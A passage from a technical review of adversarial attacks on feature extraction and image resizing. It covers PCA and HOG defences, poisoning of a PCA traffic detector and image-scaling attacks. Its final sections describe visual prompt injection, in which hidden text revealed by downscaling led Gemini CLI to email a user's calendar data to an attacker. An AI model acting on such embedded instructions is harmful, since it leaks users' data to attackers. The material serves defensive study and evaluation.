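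Trimming silence also doesn't remove cues that nobody has identified. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) used optimisation to alter synthetic speech so that a detector would accept it as human, while preserving the victim's voice well enough to pass a speaker check and a human listener. They report that earlier attempts failed because changing the derived features and then converting them back to sound left artefacts that detectors could recognise. They instead passed gradients back through the feature extractor and changed the waveform directly. The attack succeeded in up to 93.57% of attempts against leading detectors from the 2019 challenge, without using the detectors' internals. A detector therefore needs to be tested against this kind of attack even if it has passed every test for silence.

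## Choosing an image representation: pixels, principal components or gradient histograms

An image classifier can take as input the pixels, a few dozen principal components computed from them, or gradient histograms that summarise the edges in each part of the image. Engineers use principal components and gradient histograms to speed up training and to use simpler classifiers. Some researchers have also hoped that these features would improve security. If adversarial perturbations consist of faint detail, an extractor that discards faint detail might remove them.

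### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training pictures vary most and describes every picture by its position along those directions. It takes four steps:

1. Write each picture as a list of d numbers and subtract the average of all the training pictures.
2. Compute the d by d covariance matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the average, over the training pictures, of centred pixel i times centred pixel j.
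3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v, each of length 1, for which Cv = λv. They are perpendicular to one another, and λ is the variance of the data along v.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by λ, keep the first k and make them the rows of a matrix M. The derived features of a picture are M times its centred pixels.

Suppose images had only two pixels, each with a variance of 1, and the covariance between them was 0.98 because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 1.98, and (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 0.02. Keeping only the first preserves 99% of the variance. The remaining feature stays the same if an attacker raises one pixel by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, but raising both by 0.1 changes it by 0.14, the full ℓ2 size of the perturbation.

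Real pictures are similarly redundant. On the MNIST digits, Bhagoji and colleagues needed only 331 of 784 principal components to keep 99% of the variance. Keeping even fewer removes most random noise. If noise is spread evenly over all 784 directions and the extractor keeps 25, the remaining noise has 3.2% of the original squared ℓ2 norm, or 18% of the original ℓ2 norm.

An attacker who knows M has no reason to change the image along the other 759 directions. Because the rows of M are perpendicular and have length 1, MMᵀ is the identity matrix. The smallest perturbation in ℓ2 norm that produces a feature change d is therefore Mᵀd, which has the same norm as d, so PCA doesn't weaken it. Any protection against this attacker has to come from the classifier, which can no longer rely on the components that PCA drops.

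### The gain for simple classifiers

That protection can be substantial for a linear classifier, which often puts large weights on low-variance components. Bhagoji and colleagues measured it on MNIST and on smartphone motion recordings of six activities, such as walking and sitting. Each recording has 561 features. They tested linear classifiers and small fully connected networks, in which each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every input. The attackers in this table knew both M and the classifier.

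| Data and classifier | Components kept | Accuracy without and with PCA | ℓ2 change needed without and with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 80 of 784 | 91.5%, 90.6% | 0.16, 0.95 (to fool 50%) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 of 784 | 97.5%, 96.7% | 1.5, 2.16 (to fool 90%) |
| Motion recordings, linear | 70 of 561 | 96.7%, 94.4% | 0.65, 0.93 (to fool 90%) |

The required change rose almost sixfold in the first row but only about 1.4-fold in the other two. (Bhagoji and colleagues describe the rise from 0.65 to 0.93 as a doubling, but it is an increase of 43%.) The classifier is still fragile after the sixfold gain, because a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.95 fooled it on half the digits. Shifting every pixel of a 28 by 28 picture by nine of its 255 brightness steps is a slightly larger change, with an ℓ2 size of about 0.99.

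Attackers who didn't know about PCA did much worse. Perturbations of size 0.5, computed for the original linear classifier, fooled that classifier 99% of the time but the version with 80 components only 2% of the time, presumably because PCA discarded most of each perturbation. When the attacker took PCA into account, perturbations of the same size succeeded 19.75% of the time. A tester who tried only the uninformed attack would have underestimated the success rate about tenfold.

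Anti-whitening, which shrinks the low-variance components instead of dropping them, protected the small network slightly better than PCA did. A single-step gradient attack of size 1.5 succeeded 72.4% of the time without a defence, 39.2% with PCA using 40 components and 34.4% with anti-whitening. Anti-whitening also reduced accuracy less, to 97.3% compared with 96.7% for PCA.

### Comparison with a convolutional network

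Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the MNIST experiment with the same kind of fully connected network. They trained 26 versions that kept between 9 and 784 principal components and attacked each one with full knowledge of it. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring perturbations nearly three times as large as the version with all 784. Versions with fewer than 25 components were less accurate.

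Carlini and Wagner's experiment confirms the effect that Bhagoji and colleagues reported, with a larger gain than the 1.4-fold one they found for a network. Differences between the experiments could explain the larger gain. For example, Carlini and Wagner made the network predict a particular wrong class, while Bhagoji and colleagues accepted any wrong class.

But Carlini and Wagner also compared these models with convolutional networks, which slide the same small sets of weights across the whole image and so use information about which pixels are neighbours. Even without a defence, almost any standard convolutional network was harder to attack than the best PCA model and more accurate, at 99.5% compared with about 97%. An engineer who feeds principal components straight into the classifier loses the benefit of convolution, because the components have no spatial arrangement.

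To separate the effect of PCA from that of the network, Carlini and Wagner projected each picture onto the first K principal components, converted the result back into a 784-pixel picture and trained a convolutional network on these reconstructed pictures. With at least 25 components, the network reached 99% accuracy but was no more robust than one trained on the original pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues had themselves found that PCA made a convolutional network only marginally more robust.

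Both sets of measurements can therefore be right. Bhagoji and colleagues measured how much PCA improves a given simple classifier, and Carlini and Wagner measured whether the improved classifier beats a convolutional network, the obvious alternative. One likely reason for the difference is that a fully connected network can put a large weight on a single pixel or an odd combination of distant pixels, while a convolutional network must use the same weights across the whole image. PCA would then remove a weakness that the convolutional network hardly has. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

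*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still calls dimensionality reduction a useful technique for isolating adversarial noise. The evidence above supports this claim for attackers who don't know about the reduction, but not for white-box attackers.

### Sparse components and adversarial training

Ordinary principal components tend to give some weight to nearly every pixel, which helps an attacker who is allowed to change every pixel slightly. If a component has 784 equal weights of 1/28, a change of ε in every pixel changes its value by 784ε/28 = 28ε. A component with weights of 1/7 on only 49 pixels has the same length, but the same attack changes its value by only 7ε. Sparse PCA is designed to find components of this second kind, though they capture somewhat less variance.

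*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary and sparse principal components on MNIST and on a two-class task from CIFAR-10. It reports that small networks trained on sparse components lost accuracy more gradually as attacks grew stronger, in both white-box and black-box tests.

For linear classifiers they also give an exact guarantee. Suppose the score is uᵀMx + b and lies a distance m on the correct side of zero. Then no perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of up to ε can change the answer, provided that

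m > ε‖Mᵀu‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The vector Mᵀu contains the weights that the whole pipeline gives to the original pixels, so an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by exactly ε‖Mᵀu‖₁. The guarantee for ℓ2 perturbations has the same form, with the ℓ2 norm of Mᵀu.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity improves both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ guarantees, but their argument is stronger for ℓ∞. Their general ℓ2 bound depends on the largest singular value of M, which is exactly 1 for ordinary PCA and at least 1 for sparse components of length 1. Their study compares only these two kinds of component, so it doesn't show whether either would beat a convolutional network on pixels.

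Bhagoji and colleagues suggested combining PCA with adversarial training. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes such a combination on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The researchers widened the networks to offset the capacity lost to PCA, but accuracy in the adversarially trained networks still dropped significantly on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Standard networks may behave differently from these, which had an architecture designed for interpretability, but there is no reason to assume the benefits of the two defences add up.

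### Late components as an alarm

A system can also use the low-variance components to detect attacks, by rejecting any picture with unusually large values in them. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this after observing that adversarial pictures differ from ordinary ones mainly in these components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST and looked for its cause.

The pixels near the edge of an MNIST picture are almost always black, and the last principal components consist almost entirely of those pixels. The last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack brightens the border a little, which shows up in the late components. The detector relied on this peculiarity of MNIST. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary pictures.

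Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it. A gradient attack on a PCA pipeline automatically leaves the dropped components unchanged, because the perturbation Mᵀd is zero in those components. Carlini and Wagner attacked a convolutional network on PCA-projected images this way, and they needed no larger perturbations than for an ordinary convolutional network.

Applying PCA inside the network didn't make it a reliable way to detect adversarial pictures either. Another detector applied PCA to the values in convolutional layers. Its designers reported that the first stage caught 80% of adversarial pictures with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack on MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial pictures and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary ones. The complete detector, which rejects a picture if any stage flags it, rejected 92% of ordinary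 pictures.

In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2020), Jere, Herbig and colleagues avoid the problem of dataset-wide components by applying PCA to the rows of one photograph at a time. They rebuild the photograph from fewer and fewer of its own 224 components until the network's prediction changes, then record the number of components used and the network's confidence. A small classifier trained on these two numbers detected adversarial photographs at an average rate of 93.36% across three networks and three attacks.

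The attacks in that study targeted the networks and didn't try to evade the detector, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would perform against an informed attacker. If the detector is wrong equally often about ordinary photographs, it would reject about one in 15 of them. Jere and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner as having shown that PCA is an effective defence against certain attacks on small datasets. That reading is generous, because Carlini and Wagner found PCA insecure against white-box attacks.

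### What a gradient histogram keeps

A histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, describes the edges in each part of a picture. The extractor first converts the picture to greyscale. At each pixel, it subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's to get a horizontal difference a, and computes a vertical difference b in the same way. The strength of the edge at that pixel is √(a² + b²), and its orientation is the angle of the vector (a, b).

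The extractor then divides the picture into square cells of, for example, 8 by 8 pixels. Within each cell, it adds up the edge strengths separately for, say, six ranges of orientation. It then groups neighbouring cells into blocks and divides the numbers in each block by their ℓ2 norm, which cancels differences in contrast. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 64 8-by-8-pixel cells, so with one cell per block, HOG turns 4,096 grey values into 384 numbers.

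This method gives many different images the same features. Adding the same brightness to every pixel doesn't change the differences between pixels, so the features stay the same. The common version also treats opposite angles as the same orientation, so a greyscale photograph and its negative have identical features. That is useful for finding pedestrians, because a dark coat against a light wall has the same outline as a light coat against a dark one. The loss of colour can be more serious. If two road signs differ only in colour and converting them to greyscale gives them the same greys, no classifier that uses only HOG features can tell them apart.

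Dividing by the norm can also amplify faint textures. It gives the features of every block about the same overall magnitude, so a barely visible texture in a patch of clear sky can count as much as a strong outline elsewhere. Software usually adds a small constant to the divisor, but this suppresses only textures that are faint compared with that constant.

### Gradient histograms under transferred attacks

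Because HOG adds up edges over whole cells and sorts their angles into a few ranges, it might smooth out perturbations designed for a neural network. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels. They computed perturbations for VGG16, a convolutional network, without using any knowledge of HOG. They then gave the altered pictures to classifiers trained on the HOG features of unaltered ones.

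Both attacks had a main limit of 4/255 per pixel. The single-step attack moves each pixel by the full limit in the direction that increases the network's error. The iterative attack takes ten smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time.

For the single-step attack, they report relative accuracy losses of 16.6% to 59.1%, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. AlexNet, an older convolutional network that works on pixels, lost 14.4%. They conclude that HOG provides no inherent defence, which is probably right, but the 59.1% is misleading because the starting accuracies appear to be for pictures the classifiers had already seen in training. For one of the HOG settings, the next table compares these accuracies with the cross-validated ones, which come from pictures held back from training.

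| Classifier on HOG features | Cross-validated accuracy | Reported accuracy before attack | Accuracy under single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier did better on attacked training pictures than on unaltered pictures it had never seen. Most of its apparent loss therefore probably occurred because the attack changed the training pictures just enough that they no longer matched the copies it had memorised. The same applies to the kernel support vector machine, which produced the 59.1% figure.

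The linear support vector machine had memorised almost nothing, so its relative loss of 34.8% is more trustworthy. Across the seven HOG settings tested at this perturbation limit, this loss ranged from 24.5% to 40.5%. Its fall of 14.6 percentage points in the table is close to AlexNet's 13.

Hsain and colleagues also report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered pictures, which is hard to reconcile with perturbations of at most 8/255. For a picture with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, a change within that limit can't push the similarity below 0.998. Either they calculated the similarity in an unusual way or the perturbations were larger than stated, in which case the losses are exaggerated.

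The single-step attack did more damage than the iterative one in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and settings. Against VGG16 itself, the iterative attack did more damage, reducing accuracy to about 1%, compared with about 18% under the single-step attack. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the iterative attack exploits details specific to VGG16, which HOG doesn't preserve. HOG can't be the whole explanation, because the single-step attack also transferred better to AlexNet, which doesn't use HOG. AlexNet's accuracy was 77% under the single-step attack and 83% under the iterative one.

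Part of the difference may come from the amount of noise. The single-step attack moves nearly every pixel by the full limit, while the iterative attack can leave many pixels short of it, so its perturbations tend to have a smaller ℓ2 size. Random changes of the same size would be a useful control, but Hsain and colleagues compared only unaltered, single-step and iterative pictures. The difference is a reason for reviewers to include a single-step attack in any transfer test, even if a stronger attack is available.

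Enlarging the blocks to 3 by 3 cells reduced the linear classifier's loss from 34.8% to 27.4%. Hsain and colleagues attribute this kind of improvement to averaging over a larger area. A larger block is also less likely to contain only flat background, so dividing by the norm should amplify faint texture less often.

### When attackers supply the training data

HOG uses a fixed formula, but PCA computes its components from data, so someone who contributes data can change the extractor. The best-documented case comes from network security. In 2004, Anukool Lakhina and colleagues described a detector that measures the traffic on every link of a large network and uses the first few principal components as its model of normal traffic. It raises an alarm when a new measurement has a large residual, which is the part that lies outside those components. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a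 target with traffic, normally produces a large residual.

Suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 4 on link A and 1 on link B, and the detector keeps one principal component. That component points along link A, so a flood on link B appears entirely in the residual. During the training period, an attacker randomly adds either 0 or 4 units of junk traffic to link B, with equal probability. This raises the variance of link B from 1 to 5, so the component now points along link B and a later flood there leaves no residual.

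Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this attack on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. They assumed the attacker controlled one site and injected junk traffic for a week before the flood. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. An average of 4% extra traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and 10% extra raised it to 24%. The more effective method added the most junk when traffic was already heavy.

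Slow poisoning worked even better. If the attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks. Keeping more components didn't protect the detector.

In a follow-up, *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) defended against this kind of poisoning by replacing ordinary PCA with a robust way of finding the main directions. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the largest variance, and because variance squares every deviation, a few extreme measurements can dominate it. A robust method can instead use a measure of spread such as the median absolute deviation, which hardly changes as long as most measurements are normal. The robust detector withstood the poisoning much better, but any such method depends on the attacker controlling only a limited share of the data.

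An image classifier could have the same weakness if it regularly recomputes its components from pictures that users upload. An attacker who uploads many pictures with a strong artificial pattern might bring that pattern into the first k components or push a useful component out. It is unclear how much damage this would do. In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) compare PCA with three ways of selecting original features under poisoning and other attacks, and say that the effect of feature reduction on robustness has not been explored enough.

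The simplest precaution is to compute the components once, from checked data, and then keep them fixed. If the system has to update them, an engineer can measure how far the new components have turned away from a trusted set. Comparing them only with the previous week's components can miss slow poisoning, because each weekly change is small. The averages and standard deviations used for standardisation need the same precautions.

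### Questions that decide the choice

If the system can run a convolutional network, the baseline is such a network on pixels, and a proposal to use PCA or HOG should include a white-box comparison against it. On a device that can run only a linear classifier, PCA and anti-whitening are worth testing, since both take little compute and the gain can be large.

The right test depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can alter every pixel slightly, the test should use the ℓ∞ norm, where sparse components have their clearest advantage. An attacker who can put a sticker on an object can make large changes to a few pixels, and the results above provide little evidence about that kind of attack.

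Before training a classifier, an engineer can check whether the extractor discards anything that determines the label by comparing the features of pairs of pictures that should have different labels. For road signs, the pairs should include signs that differ only in colour. If HOG gives such a pair nearly the same features, the engineer can add a few colour features or use pixels instead.

If strangers can supply the data that the extractor learns from, using a fixed formula such as HOG instead prevents them from poisoning the extractor, although they may still be able to poison the classifier that uses its features. Resizing is also a fixed formula, and most systems apply it before computing any of these representations, so the comparison should start from the uploaded image.

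## Resizing images without changing what the model sees

When a pipeline shrinks an image, the small version can show something entirely different from the large one. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein et al., 2020) gives the example of a cat photograph that turns into a dog when TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, shrinks it. Anyone who opens the file sees the cat, but the classifier receives the dog and labels it correctly, so making the classifier more robust wouldn't help.

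Xiao and colleagues introduced these *image-scaling attacks* in 2019. The attacker has a large source image S, which people will see, and a small target image T, which the model should receive. The attack is the solution to an optimisation problem: find the change Δ that

minimises ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance and every pixel of S + Δ must stay within the normal brightness range. The first part keeps the large picture close to S, and the constraint makes the reduced picture match T. Without the tolerance and the brightness limits, the answer would be the pseudo-inverse of the resizing matrix applied to T − scale(S).

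The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the output size, not anything about the classifier, and libraries offer few resizing methods. The same attack can hide poisoned training examples.

### Scaling ratio and kernel width

An attacker can nearly always make the small picture match T. The difficulty is doing so without visibly damaging S, and Quiring and colleagues traced this to two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the side length of the original picture divided by that of the reduced one. The kernel width σ describes the window of original pixels that the program averages, with certain weights, to compute one output pixel. The windows for neighbouring output pixels are β pixels apart, so if σ is smaller than β, there are gaps between them, and the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. For square pictures, the share of pixels that the program uses is at most

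r ≤ σ²/β².

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries to find the kernel widths. The last column below gives the result of their formula for OpenCV when an image is reduced from 1024 to 224 pixels per side, where β is about 4.6.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 | Pixels used by OpenCV, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.8% |
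| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β | 19% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β | 77% |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β | 100% |
| Area | β | β | β | 100% |

Bilinear scaling was the default in TensorFlow, in Caffe (which uses OpenCV) and in PyTorch (which uses Pillow), but the libraries implemented it differently. Pillow's bilinear kernel grows with the scaling ratio and covers every pixel, while TensorFlow and OpenCV leave at least 81% of the pixels unused in this example. Engineers who called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour scaling by default. Defaults can change between releases, so a reviewer has to check the installed version.

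The attacker often controls β too, by choosing the size of the upload. If someone uploads a 3024 by 3024 pixel image, OpenCV's bilinear method uses at most 2.2% of its pixels.

These numbers also determine how visible the attack is. As in the earlier example of a fourfold reduction, attacking a program that averages every window requires an ℓ2 change β times as large as attacking one that keeps single pixels.

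When Quiring and colleagues attacked area scaling with randomly paired photographs, the root-mean-square change to the large pictures was about 37% of the brightness range (reported as a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 8.6 decibels). At a scaling ratio of 5, an attack on a program that keeps single pixels would need a change of only about 7%. This fits their study with 36 participants, who did not notice most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the ratio exceeded 5.

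### Kernels that cover every pixel

The most direct remedy is to remove the gaps. Area scaling does this by weighting every pixel in the window equally, and Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods do it with wider, overlapping windows. Software documentation often calls this *anti-aliasing* because it suppresses detail too fine for the small picture, which would otherwise show up there as false patterns like those an image-scaling attack creates on purpose.

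Quiring and colleagues tested the remedies on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with VGG19 as the classifier. Their attack on Pillow's bilinear method still produced the target's label in 87% of cases, but the participants always noticed the target in the large picture. To make the attack less visible, the researchers limited most pixels to small changes, but its success rate then fell to 0% for bilinear scaling and 0.83% (one picture in 120) for bicubic scaling.

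Against area scaling, the attack always produced the target's label but largely overwrote the source image. The researchers then made the attack easier by pairing each target with the source that resembled it most after scaling. The average change fell to about 16% of the brightness range, or 16 decibels, which is slightly above the 15-decibel threshold below which they count an attack as a failure. To conclude that area scaling holds up in this case, they therefore relied on inspecting the images, where the target was always visible.

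Area scaling takes longer than nearest-neighbour scaling because it reads every pixel, and weighting them all equally can blur details that the classifier needs. It also dilutes the manipulated pixels rather than removing them. The attacker no longer gets the label they wanted, but the remaining noise sometimes prevents the classifier from finding the correct one.

### Reconstructing the decisive pixels

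A defender who can't change the resizing method can repair the image before resizing it. The defender knows which pixels the scaler will read, so a filter can replace each of them with the median of the surrounding pixels that the scaler doesn't read, or with one of those pixels chosen at random. Quiring and colleagues used windows of 2β by 2β pixels.

Both filters stopped every standard attack. The median filter preserved the classifier's original answer for 98.9% to 99.6% of ordinary pictures, depending on the library and method. The random filter did so for only 89.1% to 98.0%, because it adds noise. The median filter's time per output pixel grows with the square of the scaling ratio, but in these tests both filters took about a tenth as long as VGG19.

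The researchers also attacked the filters with full knowledge of how they work. The median filter withstood these attacks until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20% left obvious traces. But all these attackers were trying to hide a complete second picture, which requires large changes to the decisive pixels.

### Detecting manipulated pictures

A robust scaler blocks an attack but doesn't reveal that anyone tried it, so detection is still useful for finding the attacker or for checking a public dataset before training on it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares two detection approaches on attacks against all three libraries.

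The first uses the picture's frequency spectrum. An image-scaling attack changes pixels at regular intervals, which produces peaks in the spectrum. The defender knows the scaling ratio and can calculate where these peaks should be, which helps distinguish them from the peaks in ordinary photographs. A method that measures the distance between expected and actual peaks classified every test picture correctly when the attack replaced the whole image. An earlier method, which counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, did no better than guessing.

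The second approach works on the pixels. Shrinking the picture, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original gave an accuracy of 98.5%. Comparing the picture before and after the median filter gave 99.8%.

The perfect score doesn't rule out false alarms. The test found none among about 290 ordinary pictures, but with so few, the true rate could still be around 1%. On a service with a million uploads a day, that would mean up to 10,000 false alarms daily.

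Small changes are much harder to detect. The researchers used scaling attacks to add a black box of 225 pixels to the reduced picture, which is 0.4% of its area, as an attacker might do to poison training data. The best method reached an accuracy of 89.8% and the best pixel-based one 76.4%. Since half the test pictures were ordinary ones, which the methods nearly always recognised as such, these figures correspond to catching about 81% and 54% of the attacks. (The study describes the pixel-based result as detecting at least three out of four attacks, but that is its accuracy.)

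An attacker who knows about the frequency method can disguise the peaks. This reduced the accuracy of the best method for detecting whole-image attacks from 100% to 62%. The attack still produced the intended label 99% of the time, although the large pictures lost some brightness and contrast. Quiring and colleagues recommend combining the frequency and pixel-based methods because they expect the pixel-based ones to withstand informed attackers when the whole image changes. For the method that shrinks and enlarges the picture, they base this on reading the library code rather than on trying to evade the detector.

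### Attacking the scaler and the classifier together

An attacker may need only a small adversarial perturbation rather than a complete hidden picture, and the gaps between windows make the perturbation easier to produce. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) adapted existing label-only black-box attacks to concentrate their changes on the pixels that the scaler weights most heavily. The attacks targeted ResNet-50, using ImageNet pictures that OpenCV's bilinear method reduced from 672 to 224 pixels per side.

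The next table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations from one of these attacks. Gao and colleagues divided the sizes by the scaling ratio so that images of different resolutions could be compared.

| What the attacker faced | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.78 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Unprotected resizing and classifier | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
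| Median filter, resizing and classifier | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The gain from unprotected resizing is about what the kernel width predicts. Quiring and colleagues note in their 2023 study that OpenCV's bilinear method effectively keeps single pixels when the ratio is an odd whole number, because each sampling point then falls exactly on a pixel. At a ratio of 3, it ignores eight pixels in nine. In a second experiment, with photographs of faces, the perturbation after 10,000 queries was 5.26 for the classifier alone, 1.73 at a ratio of 3 and 1.03 at a ratio of 5. The last two are almost exactly a third and a fifth of the first. These figures are divided by the ratio, and the perturbation's size before that division hardly changed, which matches what Sitawarin and colleagues measured for resizing that keeps single pixels.

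Gao and colleagues conclude that four of the five defences they tested are ineffective, but one of the four, the median filter, did make the attack harder. With the filter, the attacker had to change the image about two and a half times as much as with unprotected resizing. That was still almost 30% less change than an attack on the classifier alone needed, so the resizing step remained a weakness.

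The median filter works better against large changes than small ones. In a simplified window with the brightness values 0.41, 0.46, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.90, the median is 0.50. An attacker has to change two values by about 0.4 each to raise the median to 0.90, but only one value by 0.02 to raise it to 0.52. If the filter used an average instead, the attacker would have to change the values by a total of 0.10 to get the same shift of 0.02.

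The other three ineffective defences were detectors that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021. These detectors look for traces of a hidden picture, but the perturbations were too small to leave any. The better detectors from 2023 have not been tested against the joint attack, because Quiring and colleagues excluded it from their study.

The fifth defence, the random filter, withstood attack. It selects each pixel in the window with equal probability, so on average the filter and the scaler together act like area scaling. Gao and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on OpenCV's area scaling and Pillow's bilinear method and found that the resizing gave the attacker no advantage. They recommend such scaling methods over add-on filters and detectors, but acknowledge that switching can reduce accuracy or require retraining.

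Even with these methods, the classifier is as easy to fool as it would be without resizing. The protection also applies only to the ℓ2 size of the change.

The scaling-aware attack also outperformed the ordinary attack on Tencent's commercial image analysis service. With 3,000 queries per picture, at a cost of $1.18, it succeeded on 51.7% of pictures, compared with 21.8% for the ordinary attack with the same limit on the perturbation.

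### Hidden instructions in deployed assistants

Many current assistants use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. These models can read instructions in a picture, and an assistant may follow them as if they came from the user, which is a form of *prompt injection*. Newer models are less likely to require a fixed picture size, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads.

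In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated pictures whose hidden text became readable only after this reduction. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists these affected systems:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
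- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an assistant from another company

These were demonstrations without success rates, so they establish that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

The most serious demonstration was on Gemini CLI. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and hidden text in it instructed the assistant to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The assistant did so without asking the user because it had access to Zapier, a service that connects applications, in a default configuration that approved every action automatically. Gemini CLI also showed no preview of the reduced picture, while Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original instead.

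Trail of Bits advises developers to avoid downscaling and limit the dimensions of uploads instead. Even a generous limit helps, as the formula for r shows. If uploads are at most twice as wide and high as the model's input, even a bilinear kernel of width 2 leaves no gaps. If downscaling is necessary, developers should show users the picture that the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. Sensitive actions prompted by text in a picture should require the user's explicit confirmation, which also protects against instructions that arrive in other ways.

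Trail of Bits also warn against relying on the choice of resizing algorithm. Area scaling did well against attacks that exploit unevenly weighted pixels, but text can also become readable after downscaling for another reason.

### Text that only becomes readable when the picture shrinks

A large word made of slight differences in brightness can be hard to read when a busy texture, such as foliage or woven fabric, covers it. Averaging removes the texture and leaves the word. This works without giving any pixel a special weight, so a kernel that covers every pixel can help reveal the text.

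Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested pictures of this kind in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026). They combined 30 short instructions with 10 scenes to make 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, and fixed the set before showing any of it to the four commercial models they tested. Each model described every picture at full size and again after it was reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. An attack counted as successful only if the model reported the instruction at the small size but not at full size. A separate model judged this from the written descriptions alone.

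The average success rate was 58.75%, with individual models between 54% and 63%. Pictures from an existing generator that hides patterns in scenes reached 41.08%. The rate fell steeply when the researchers reduced the same pictures less severely:

| Reduced size, pixels per side | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly works under aggressive reduction. That holds for the pictures they tested, but the training procedure selected for text that becomes readable at 64 pixels. Pictures made for a reduction to 224 pixels might work better at that size, which the experiment didn't test. The researchers did the shrinking themselves, so the results don't show that any of the four commercial services reduces uploads to 64 pixels. They also didn't test whether people could read the text at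 full size.

They then placed the pictures on web pages that two of the models used by clicking and typing. GPT-4o reported the hidden instruction in 30.33% of runs, compared with 12.67% for baseline pictures, and Gemini 3 Flash reported it in 67.67%, compared with 37.33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the models were told to look for hidden text.

The models rarely acted on what they read. Gemini 3 Flash took an action that served the attacker in 4.00% of runs, against a baseline of 2.33%, and GPT-4o did so in 3.67%, against a baseline of 1.67%. If each condition had 300 runs, as the size of the test set suggests, the differences are five and six runs, and neither is large enough on its own to rule out chance.

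Standard image processing did little to stop the attack. In a separate test with 100 pictures and a smaller model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area scaling. A median filter, blurring, JPEG compression and random masking all left the rate between 67% and 69%.

Zhao and colleagues' consistency check, ScaleGuard, worked better. It has a model read the full-size picture and nine smaller versions, made with three methods at three sizes, and rejects the picture if text that is absent at full size appears consistently in the smaller versions. On 70 new attack pictures, ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the researchers retrained the attack once with knowledge of the detector, ScaleGuard cut the success rate on 40 further pictures from 42.5% to 15.0%.

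Zhao and colleagues found no false alarms among 110 ordinary pictures in these two tests. That is encouraging, but 110 pictures are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate on a busy service, and the check needs ten readings per picture. The attack success rates also depend heavily on what counts as reading the text. With a stricter judge, the rates in the first test were 15.7% without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it.

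### Comparing the model's input with the original

A developer can look for both kinds of attack by comparing what the model receives with what the user uploaded:

1. Save the exact picture that enters the model, at the last point before it does so. A separate script that repeats the resizing may use a different library and miss the problem.
2. Reduce the uploaded picture to the same size with several other methods, including area scaling and an anti-aliased bilinear method.
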